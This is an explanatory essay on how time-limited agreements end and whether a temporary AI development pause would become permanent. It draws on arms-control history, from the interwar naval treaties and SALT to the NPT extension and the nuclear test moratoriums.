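# Time-limited agreements and whether temporary AI pauses become permanent

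## What is a time-limited agreement, and how can it end?

A time-limited agreement is one whose text sets a date or event at which its limits end unless the parties act. In *The Continent of International Law*, a study of how governments design treaties, Koremenos took a random sample from the United Nations' treaty register and found that the typical agreement has a finite duration. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had an end date. Governments and scientists have also declared moratoriums, which halt an activity by law, treaty or voluntary promise and are usually described as temporary.

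Some researchers now want the same for artificial intelligence. An AI pause would halt the development of AI systems beyond a stated level while existing systems stayed in use. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) outlines Plan A, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

Critics of temporary pauses fear that a pause will never end, or that it will end in a faster race. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that somebody with an interest in the limits could spend money and effort on keeping them after safe and beneficial development had become possible. The fear of a faster race is based on the idea of an overhang, the unused chips and better methods that can accumulate while a limit holds and that developers can quickly put to work once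 it ends. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project itself warns that compute left idle under an international agreement could lead to very fast development afterwards.

The second fear applies to long pauses as well as short ones. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within some years or decades, and that the race would then resume, possibly in worse geopolitical conditions.

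Some people would also welcome an indefinite pause. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, argues in the podcast episode *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that stays until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. He grants that such a ban could leave many developers just short of superintelligence and ready to race, but he thinks it could also become easier to keep as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on its end. Whether an endless pause counts as a failure depends on whether the danger that justified it remains.

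### What an AI limit would limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but a rule needs a more definite threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate about pausing AI, in which the example was any model trained with more compute than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The frontier has since moved far past GPT-4, and any threshold tied to a particular model will become outdated in the same way as AI advances.

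Gan defines compute as the chips, data centers and electricity that a lab uses. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make one model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that the chips carry out during training. A compute cap is an upper limit on the number of these operations.

A compute cap would slow progress but not stop it, because researchers keep finding methods that get the same ability from less computation. Finke points out that this algorithmic progress would continue under a cap, as would improvements in training data. As an illustration, suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After five years under a fixed cap, a lab could build a model that would have needed 2^5, or 32, times the cap at the start.

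The two inputs affect each other, though. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as the result of experiments, which need compute. So a limit on a lab's total compute would also slow its search for better methods, but a limit on the size of a single training run would leave most smaller experiments unaffected.

The alternative to counting FLOP is a capability threshold, a defined level of AI ability at which a commitment begins, changes or ends. Finke's examples include a system that can replicate itself without human help and one that can carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. A capability threshold is tied directly to the danger, while training compute is only a proxy for it. Finke still prefers compute thresholds for now, partly because nobody has written a specification of ability levels that would withstand a developer's attempts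 to get around it.

### The devices for ending a limit

The simplest time limit is a fixed expiry date. *SALT I* (1972), a US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, was to last five years unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. This also made it an interim agreement, meant to hold until the parties negotiated a fuller one. In domestic law, a provision that ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it is usually called a sunset clause.

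In a renewal vote, the parties decide at the deadline whether to extend the agreement. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) had a fifteen-year term, which the parties could agree to extend by five years, according to Finke. A review conference is weaker because the parties must meet to examine how the agreement is working but need not decide whether it continues. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are due to hold one every five years.

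A withdrawal clause lets one party leave on its own, normally after a notice period and often only for certain stated reasons. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences. One departure ends a treaty between two states, but a treaty with many parties may continue. The Non-Proliferation Treaty stayed in force for everyone else after North Korea announced its exit in 2003.

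A time-limited agreement can end when a stated condition is met. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would delay superintelligence until proper safeguards exist, which could take decades. In Finke's terms, a relaxation condition loosens the limits once the parties meet it, for example by raising a compute cap one step, and a termination condition is a relaxation condition that ends the agreement altogether. Finke reviewed a set of arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria that would void it entirely. An AI pause designed to end on proof of safety would therefore have very little treaty practice to follow.

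The last device is replacement by a new agreement. New START, a US–Russian treaty on nuclear arsenals, superseded a 2002 treaty when it entered into force in 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Treaties tend to combine these devices. According to the U.S. Department of Defense summary, New START was to last ten years unless a later agreement superseded it. It also had an optional extension of up to five years and a clause allowing withdrawal with three months' notice.

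### The default rule

The default rule is what happens if the deadline arrives and nobody acts, or if the parties meet and can't agree. Here are two versions of an invented clause.

> Version A: No party shall train an AI model with more than 10^26 FLOP. This limit ends on 1 January 2032 unless all parties agree to renew it.

> Version B: No party shall train an AI model with more than 10^26 FLOP. This limit continues after 1 January 2032 unless all parties agree to lift it.

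Both versions have the same cap, date and voting rule. Under Version A, a government that wants to race can end the cap by refusing to sign the renewal, while under Version B, a government that wants the cap to stay can keep it by refusing to sign the release. The risk of a race is therefore higher under Version A, and the risk of an endless pause is higher under Version B.

The default matters more as the number of parties grows. Finke imagines an agreement among roughly 33 states, the NATO members and China. If each were 90 percent likely to agree to a change, and each decided independently, all 33 would agree about 3 percent of the time (0.9^33 ≈ 0.03). Allies don't decide independently, so the real chance would be higher, but a unanimity rule with that many members would still usually leave the default in place. As a remedy, Finke suggests naming a smaller group of signatories whose agreement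 is enough.

For Ord, a "pause" implies that development resumes automatically, while a "moratorium" stays in place until society decides to reverse it. He prefers a moratorium. Others use the terms more loosely, and many moratoriums have had expiry dates, so a proposal's label is a poor guide to whether it ends by default.

Drafts can also leave the default unclear. Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years, during which a new organization proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they may agree either to extend the agreement by two years or to terminate it. If they can't agree on that either, the limits presumably lapse, since the agreement was to end after five years, but a treaty would need to specify the outcome.

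### What treaty law adds

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) provides background rules for treaties between states. It entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties. It does not cover national laws or promises by AI companies.

Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the two ordinary ways to end a treaty. Parties can end or leave it as its provisions allow, or they can end it at any time if all of them consent. So no treaty is permanent if all its parties want to end it. An AI treaty could outlive its purpose only if some party wanted to keep it or nobody acted to end it.

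Article 56 covers treaties with no terms on termination or withdrawal. A party may not withdraw from such a treaty on its own unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, based on the fastest frontier data-center buildout to date, which took about that long.

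A treaty with no provision for ending therefore works much like Version B. Koremenos similarly writes that end dates can be seen as deliberate departures from a default of indefinite duration. The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, which would matter for any AI treaty. However, Koremenos cites two legal scholars who argue that the rule in the convention's Article 56 is also customary law, which generally binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

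Article 62 also lets a party leave after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A party that caused the change by its own breach can't rely on Article 62. Finke thinks a likely trigger would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

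That reading looks doubtful because people who write about AI treaties discuss this scenario, and a government would struggle to argue that it didn't foresee a danger it had in mind during negotiations. A withdrawal clause that names the scenario would be much safer than relying on Article 62.

Article 60 lets one side of a two-party treaty terminate or suspend it if the other commits a material breach. Article 70 releases the parties from any further duty to perform a treaty once it ends, so any restraint they show afterwards is voluntary as far as that treaty goes.

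### Five outcomes

How a limit ends in law and what the parties then do are separate matters. Taking both into account gives five outcomes:

- *Replaced by a lasting regime.* Standing rules take over from the temporary limit. They may prohibit the activity, or they may permit it under supervision.
- *Renewed repeatedly.* The limit keeps an end date, and the parties keep moving it.
- *Lapsed in law but still observed.* The legal duty is gone, and the parties stay within the old limits anyway.
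- *Lapsed into competition.* The limit ends and the parties take up the activity again as rivals.
- *Broken before its term.* A party cheats, suspends its participation or walks out before the agreed date or condition arrives.

The last outcome includes both lawful and unlawful conduct, because a party that uses a withdrawal clause properly has broken no rule. Both can create much the same practical problem for the other side. A breakout is a party's move, secret or open, past an agreed limit to gain an advantage. The key factor is then the response window, the time the other parties have to respond before the advantage becomes decisive. Gan argues that this window shrinks during an AI pause because installed compute keeps growing while the permitted frontier stays fixed.

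One agreement can have several outcomes over time. The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021, Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending implementation, and the treaty has since expired.

If rivals start competing again after a limit ends, that is also weaker evidence for the second fear than it may seem. The fear is of a *faster* race, so the comparison should be with the race that would have happened without a limit. Rivals who resume building after a ten-year pause may still be behind where they would have been without it.

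### What "permanent" means

A limit is permanent in law when it has no end date and stays in force until someone decides to end it. It is permanent in practice when the parties keep observing it with no end in sight, regardless of its written terms.

An agreement's stated duration can easily differ from how long it holds in practice. The ABM Treaty was of unlimited duration and lasted thirty years. The Biological Weapons Convention is also of unlimited duration, and no party has ever withdrawn, yet Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation while president of Russia. An AI pause with a two-year sunset clause would be temporary only on paper if legislators renewed it every two years without much debate. An expiry date therefore does not fully address critics' fear of an endless pause. Supporters of a lasting ban also cannot secure one just by writing "unlimited duration" into the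 agreement.

No particular number of years separates a long pause from a permanent one, and how long a pause feels depends partly on how fast the technology advances. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, it would double ten times during a five-year pause like the one in Plan A, leaving developers with about a thousand times the compute they had at the start.

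## Which temporary arms limits grew into lasting ones?

Three limits on nuclear weapons that began as temporary measures led to decades of restraint. A 1972 US–Soviet missile freeze had a five-year term, and new treaties eventually replaced it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, initially had a 25-year term, and its members made it permanent in 1995. Most nuclear-armed states have also refrained from test explosions since the 1990s, although the treaty banning them has never entered into force.

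Relations between the Cold War rivals improved before several of these steps, so it is hard to tell whether the temporary limits led to the lasting ones or better relations produced both.

### From the missile freeze to START I

The Interim Agreement was the half of SALT I that covered offensive missiles. An official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) calls it a holding action. Neither side could start building new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), so the United States stayed at 1,054 and the Soviet Union at an estimated 1,618. Each could add submarine launchers, up to a total of 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but above a set level it had to scrap an older launcher for each new one.

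These ceilings favoured the Soviet Union on paper, but the United States was ahead in bombers and in warheads per missile, which the agreement did not limit. A five-year term made the deal easier to accept because neither government had to live with the imbalance permanently. Congress still passed a resolution asking that any future treaty give the United States levels no lower than the Soviet ones, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*.

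By default, the limits would lapse. American negotiators tried to discourage a lapse by declaring that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if there was no fuller agreement within five years. There was none by the deadline, 3 October 1977, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

Jimmy Carter had approved a way around the deadline that August in *Memorandum From President Carter to Vice President Mondale, Secretary of State Vance*. Each government would separately announce that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement after it expired, as long as talks continued and the other side did the same. The United States announced this on 23 September, and the Soviet Union followed two days later.

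Both governments expected the gap to be short. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting that month at which Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told Carter that work on the next treaty was in its final stage. They were 50 launchers apart on one of the main ceilings, with Carter asking for 1,200 and Gromyko offering 1,250. The two governments did not sign SALT II until June 1979.

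SALT II, which would have set equal ceilings for both sides through 1985, never entered into force. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering the treaty. According to an official history on the Federation of American Scientists website, each signatory still had a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose until it made clear that it would not join. Both sides also promised to observe the terms as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan kept this policy as president, even while accusing the Soviet Union of violations, and dropped it on 26 May 1986, after the treaty would have expired. That November the United States exceeded one of the treaty's ceilings by fitting cruise missiles to another B-52 bomber.

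START I followed in 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 "accountable" warheads, and *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the talks, describes it as the first agreement to make major cuts in both. It entered into force in December 1994. For the seventeen years between the expiry of the Interim Agreement and that date, no treaty in force capped the two countries' long-range offensive weapons. For about half of that time, the only ceilings were promises that either side could have withdrawn by announcing it.

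START I lasted its full fifteen years and expired on 5 December 2009. The parties chose to negotiate a replacement rather than extend it, but they missed the deadline. The day before the treaty expired, Presidents Obama and Medvedev declared that their countries would keep working together in its spirit. Inspections still stopped, and New START did not take effect until February 2011.

START II, signed in 1993, would have lowered the warhead limit to between 3,000 and 3,500 and banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Both countries ratified it, but it never took effect, and Russia declared it void in 2002 after the United States left the ABM Treaty, according to Good Authority's *Good to Know*.

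### What each agreement passed on

The negotiators of each agreement reused a good deal of the previous one, including parts of agreements that had expired or never taken effect.

| | Interim Agreement (1972) | SALT II (1979) | START I (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ceilings | Missile launchers only, at unequal levels | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 accountable warheads each |
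| Counting multiple warheads | No rule | If one missile of a type had flown with them, the whole type counted | Each missile type counted as carrying a set number |
| Verification | Satellites and other remote means | The same, plus an agreed database and limits on encrypting test data | The same, plus on-site inspections |
| Forum for disputes | Standing Consultative Commission | Standing Consultative Commission | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission |

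The counting rule for multiple warheads shows how this worked. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. A satellite photograph of a silo doesn't show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so the United States wanted to count every launcher of a given type as a MIRV launcher if any launcher of that type had held a missile with MIRVs.

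The test case was 120 silos near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Soviet Ukraine, which looked like silos for a MIRVed missile but contained an older type. In August 1977 Carter was ready to exempt them for three years if Moscow accepted the rule everywhere else. Gromyko complained that the problem was artificial, but by the end of September he had agreed to count all of them, a decision he called quite painful. The rule went into SALT II, and START I applied a similar approach to warheads.

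The Standing Consultative Commission, where the two sides raised complaints about compliance, also outlasted the Interim Agreement, because the ABM Treaty that had created it remained in force. In September 1979, two years after the Interim Agreement expired, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee heard from the current and former US commissioners about how the commission was working. Time's *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* (1978) quotes an American arms-control expert who called the Soviet record generally good, but also reports fears in Congress of underhanded violations.

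### Did arsenals rise under the early ceilings?

Warhead numbers kept growing under SALT I because it capped launchers but not warheads. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used papers from a Soviet official's archive to count the Soviet ICBM force year by year, and found 1,293 missiles in 1972 and 1,398 in 1980. By the mid-1970s, however, the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1945-1996*, reproduce Pentagon estimates that the Soviet total for all strategic warheads rose from 5,000 in January 1979 to 7,000 two years later, while the American total barely moved from about 9,000. They consider these estimates too low for both countries. Algorithmic progress weakens a compute cap in much the same way.

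It is less clear that the ceilings *caused* the growth in warheads. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Arms control, total warhead numbers, defence expenditure* (2021) argues that MIRVs let both countries make up for the curbs on missile numbers. But Podvig traces the main Soviet decisions to a debate in the late 1960s and early 1970s. His tables show that development of the first three MIRVed Soviet missiles began in 1969 and 1970, before SALT I was signed, so they would probably have been built anyway. The mistake was to leave MIRVs out of the agreement, for which *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center paper, blames Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger.

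Leaving them out also damaged the next round of talks. American officials came to fear that Soviet missiles could destroy most of their ICBMs in a first strike. Podvig shows that US intelligence greatly overestimated the accuracy of those missiles, and that the Soviet force barely reached the feared capability in 1991, a decade later than reported. Still, the fear helped worsen relations and justify a new American build-up. An interim limit that omits the fastest-moving part of a competition can therefore make a lasting agreement harder to reach.

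Under START I, the former Soviet states cut their missiles and bombers from 2,500 in 1990 to 1,760 well before the treaty's final deadline, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*. Good Authority credits the treaty with removing roughly 80 percent of all strategic nuclear weapons. That looks too high, because the treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads, about 40 percent fewer than the little over 10,000 each had before, and the two countries made further reductions outside START I.

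### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years

The NPT entered into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date. Italy and West Germany were among the states that objected, because they would have given up nuclear weapons for ever without knowing whether the nuclear powers would disarm or whether the treaty would hold back their civilian nuclear industries.

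Under the compromise in Article X, members would hold a conference twenty-five years after the treaty took effect and decide, by a majority of all members, whether to extend it indefinitely, for one more fixed period, or for a series of fixed periods. Ending it immediately was not an option. A single fixed period was the riskiest choice for anyone who wanted the treaty to survive, because Article X did not provide for another vote when that period ended. A series of periods could have given members regular chances to reconsider.

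Article X does not specify what would happen if no option won a majority, and lawyers disagreed about it before the conference. This uncertainty gave members that valued the treaty good reason to avoid a deadlock.

When the conference met in New York in April 1995, the nuclear-weapon states and their allies wanted indefinite extension. Many non-aligned states preferred a series of fixed periods, since the threat of non-renewal was their best way to put pressure on the nuclear powers. Canada gathered more than 100 co-sponsors for indefinite extension, already a majority of the members. But a narrow win in a bitter vote might have weakened the treaty, so supporters of indefinite extension bargained for wider consent. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons, proposed much of the compromise.

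On 11 May the conference adopted the extension without a vote, together with two other decisions and a resolution. One decision strengthened the five-yearly review conferences. The other set out principles for disarmament, including promises to finish negotiating a complete nuclear test ban by 1996 and to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. The resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

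Finke warns that a fixed expiry date gives interested groups a chance to influence the renewal decision. In 1995 that chance helped the least powerful states, which got promises they could hardly have won in an ordinary year.

The non-nuclear states had less success in getting those promises kept. China carried out a nuclear test on 15 May, four days after the extension decision, and France resumed testing that September. Diplomats finished the test ban on time, but negotiations on nuclear material never got going, and the Middle East has no such zone. The 2015 review conference ended without an agreed document, largely because of disputes over the Middle East. After agreeing to an indefinite term, the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire, though each can still withdraw. Making a temporary agreement permanent may therefore give the side that wanted permanence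 less reason to keep its promises.

### The test moratoriums

Nuclear testing had paused before, from 1958 to 1961. The present restraint began in October 1991, when Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year Soviet moratorium. France suspended its tests in April 1992. The US Congress attached a nine-month moratorium to a spending bill that also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, President George H. W. Bush's home state. Bush objected to the testing provision but signed the bill in October 1992.

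The default under the American law first favoured a limited return to testing and later favoured a ban. After 1 July 1993 the government could resume a small number of tests, mainly for safety and reliability, once the president had reported to Congress. After 30 September 1996 it could not test at all unless another country tested after that date.

Bill Clinton never used the permission to resume testing. In July 1993 he extended the American moratorium to September 1994, provided that no other country tested. China tested in October 1993, but Clinton still extended the moratorium to September 1995, and then until a test-ban treaty took effect.

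The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It has no end date and bans every nuclear explosion, however small. But it can take effect only after all 44 states named in it ratify it. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

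India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which met the condition in the 1992 law and lifted its ban on US tests. The United States did not resume testing, and India and Pakistan soon declared moratoriums of their own. Since then, only North Korea has announced a nuclear explosion, most recently in September 2017. The test ban treaty has helped even though it has not entered into force, because its signatories set up a preparatory organization and a worldwide network of sensors that would make a sizeable test very hard to hide.

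Restraint on nuclear testing looks weaker in 2026 than it did a few years ago. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. His energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin then asked his officials for proposals on preparing for Russian tests. In February 2026 a senior American official accused China of a secret test explosion in 2020, which China denied. The moratoriums have no expiry date, so governments don't have to renew them, but any of these governments could also lawfully end its own moratorium without notice.

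### Did the temporary step cause the lasting one?

There is a strong case that better relations were the real cause of the lasting limits. Détente, the thaw of the early 1970s, produced SALT I. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances in the Senate, and START I came only after Gorbachev had transformed relations with the West. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, told senators a month after the Interim Agreement expired that "political circumstances govern the limits of arms control", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). The first test moratoriums came as the Cold War ended, as did a wave of new NPT members, including France, China and South Africa.

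But relations don't explain everything, because some limits held even when relations were bad. Both sides went on observing most of SALT II in the early 1980s, which were among the worst years of the Cold War. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 308 heavy ICBMs in 1985, exactly the ceiling that Carter and Gromyko had confirmed eight years earlier, and 778 MIRVed ICBMs, against a SALT II limit of 820. In June 1985, Reagan announced that the Navy would dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not take the country over the treaty's limits. Test moratoriums also survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

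Bad relations seem to have blocked new agreements much more reliably than they ended existing restraint. Ratifying a treaty takes a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, but the US can keep observing old limits without a vote. A government that abandons those limits also has to explain why and expect its rival to do the same. A temporary limit can therefore preserve restraint while relations are bad, provided someone first finds a way to continue it past its expiry date.

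The NPT gives the clearest evidence that a deadline itself mattered. Diplomats set the date of the 1995 conference in 1968, when no one could know that the Cold War would be over by then. Better relations made the deal easier, but without the conference the nuclear powers would have had little reason to promise a test ban by 1996. That promise helped conclude the test-ban talks.

A third explanation is that governments kept limits that required them to give up little. Vance told the senators that American weapons programmes could go ahead as planned under the proposed SALT II. When Reagan abandoned SALT II, he said he did not expect any appreciable growth in the number of American strategic weapons. By 1992 the United States had conducted more than a thousand nuclear tests, far more than China, and a worldwide halt to testing preserved that lead. The United States could still maintain its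 arsenal with computer simulations and laboratory experiments.

These limits probably lasted in good part because they required little sacrifice. That can't be the whole explanation, since dismantling a working submarine is expensive and the American weapons laboratories had wanted more tests. But it makes the limits a weaker precedent for an AI pause, which would require companies and governments to give up something they want very much.

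## Which arms limits gave way to renewed competition when they ended?

Two temporary arms limits clearly gave way to renewed competition. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the interwar naval treaties expired. The Soviet Union broke a nearly three-year halt to nuclear testing in September 1961 and by the end of that year had set off more explosions than in any previous year.

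Two later cases are less clear. New START's limits ended in February 2026, and a month later neither side had announced that it was exceeding them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down years before its most important limits were due to expire. In all four cases relations had worsened before the end date, so the end date can only partly explain any renewed competition.

### What the naval treaties limited

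After the First World War the largest navies kept expanding. In 1920 and 1921 the United States and Japan alone laid down nineteen capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922 stopped most of that work. It gave the United States, Britain and Japan tonnage allowances in a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller allowances for France and Italy, and limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons each.

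The treaty also barred the parties from laying down new capital ships, such as battleships, until 12 November 1931, apart from two British ships and a few French and Italian ones (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States). The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the ban through 1936, though France and Italy could still build the ships they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps). It also capped smaller warships for the three largest navies.

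| Limit in tons | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Cruisers (1930) | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The two treaties had opposite default rules. The Washington treaty would run until at least 31 December 1936 and then continue until two years after any one party gave notice, when it would end for all of them. The London treaty would lapse on 31 December 1936, except for its rules on submarine warfare, and the parties promised to meet in 1935 to write a replacement. The Washington treaty still ended on the same day as the London treaty, because its default of continuing could not preserve it once one party gave notice.

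### Competition in the ships that were left out

The Washington treaty limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number. Admirals rushed to build cruisers just under 10,000 tons, above which a ship counted as a capital ship. *Arms Control and Disarmament*, from American Foreign Relations, calls this a new naval race. Over the treaty's first five years, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute. A 1927 conference at Geneva failed to cap the smaller ships, partly because the British and Americans could not agree on the size and number of cruisers.

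The 1930 London treaty closed that gap and a smaller one involving aircraft carriers. The Washington treaty counted a ship as a carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to be lighter. The London treaty redefined a carrier as any ship built to carry aircraft, whatever its displacement.

The new treaty had its own threshold, exempting surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan put heavy armament on torpedo boats below that size, and one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in March 1934. The Japanese navy then had to spend money correcting other top-heavy designs. It also expanded its air groups, which neither treaty capped.

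This displaced competition was still much smaller than the one it replaced. Cruisers cost far less than battleships, and the United States stayed well below its allowances in the 1920s. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1938) calculated that by June 1939 the country would have provided for only 69 percent of the tonnage it was allowed, and concluded that it had taken no part in a naval race. But battleships accounted for almost all of the shortfall. The same table gives about 90 percent for the other classes, and most of those ships dated from programmes begun in 1933 or later.

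### Japan's notice and the expiry of 1936

Many Japanese admirals had never accepted the 60 percent ratio, and a faction led by Katō Kanji wanted at least 70 percent. The London treaty gave Japan almost exactly 70 percent in the smaller classes combined, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi got it ratified over the faction's objections. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he died the following year. Katō's allies then drove the treaty's supporters out of the navy's senior posts. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced its withdrawal from the League of Nations in 1933.

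Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would terminate the Washington Naval Treaty. This was less than thirteen years after the signing, though Finke places the notice at the end of a 24-year period. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the ratio system. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none would. Saito added that Japan had no intention of enlarging its navy.

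In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), pointed out that two years remained to negotiate. By the time the conference met in London in December 1935, Japan was demanding equality with the two largest navies. Its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. The *Los Angeles Times* responded with "So now for a naval race!", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history.

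Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in 1936 that limited the size and armament of ships but not their number. The text held by the National Library of New Zealand has an end date of 31 December 1942, but the treaty's main limits were loosened much sooner. According to Navy General Board, the treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington signatories failed to ratify by 1 April 1937. Japan did not ratify, so the limit went back to 16 inches. In 1938 the three governments raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

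### Did the naval race start before the limits ended?

Britain and Japan began preparing to build new battleships before the limit on them lapsed. British designers started work on one in 1933 so that construction could begin as soon as the limit ended, according to Naval Gazing's *The King George V class*. In 1935 Japan began digging a dock at Yokosuka solely for the *Yamato* class, according to a U.S. Department of Defense page about the base. These would be the largest battleships ever built. Finke lists this kind of preparation among the weaknesses of a fixed time limit, since AI developers who expected a cap to lapse could spend its last years getting ready.

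Italy laid down new battleships in 1934, before the limits ended, and Germany and France followed in 1935, according to Chuck Hawks' *The Treaty Battleships*. Germany had never joined the Washington treaty. Italy used an exemption for ships it was already entitled to build, though its new ships were secretly well over 35,000 tons. The French *Richelieu* took France past the total tonnage its exemption covered.

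American building also picked up early. In 1933 President Roosevelt ordered 32 ships under a law meant to create jobs, and in 1934 Congress authorised a navy up to the full treaty limits. All of this was lawful. Japan's 1934 programme added 48 warships. *Imperial Japanese Navy (IJN)*, an online history, puts the cost at 432 million yen.

Naval construction sped up after the limits expired. Japan's 1937 programme allotted about 807 million yen to 66 ships, nearly twice as much as in 1934 before adjusting for inflation. It included the *Yamato*, laid down on 4 November 1937, and the *Musashi*, laid down the following March. Navypedia's *YAMATO battleships* lists them at 63,200 tons each, compared with the old limit of 35,000. Work on the first new American battleship also began in October 1937, according to History of War's *North Carolina class battleships*.

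Britain, the United States and Japan laid down a total of nine battleships in 1937 and 1938, after laying down none from 1923 to 1936. That was still less than half the number that the United States and Japan alone had started in 1920 and 1921. Measured by the number of ships started, the race that followed the treaties was slower than the one they had interrupted, at least until war broke out in Europe in 1939. The new ships were bigger, and the treaties had left shipyards without enough heavy work for fourteen years, so the yards needed time to recover.

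The end date mattered mostly for timing. Every navy knew when it could start building new ships, and Japan could leave without breaking its word or giving a reason. But Japan's navy had turned against the ratios years before, and a government prepared to leave the League of Nations would probably have left a permanent naval treaty too, or cheated on it.

The breakdown also had an economic side. In the 1920s governments thought that cutting arms budgets would bring prosperity. By the mid-1930s, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, they saw warship orders as a way out of the Depression.

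The two-year notice period gave the other powers warning that Japan was leaving, but it was of limited use because Japan kept the most important facts secret. According to NavWeaps, the British, German and French naval attachés in Tokyo guessed in January 1938 that Japan's new battleships would displace 45,000 tons, and the Soviet attaché thought they would barely exceed 35,000.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

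The test moratorium had no treaty and no inspectors. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it was suspending testing. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for one year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva. The United States and Britain kept testing in the meantime, and the Soviet Union resumed at the end of September. All three countries rushed to complete tests before the talks. The last Soviet test before the pause took place on 3 November, a few days after the talks opened.

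The following counts differ slightly between sources, mainly because some count explosions set off together as one test.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
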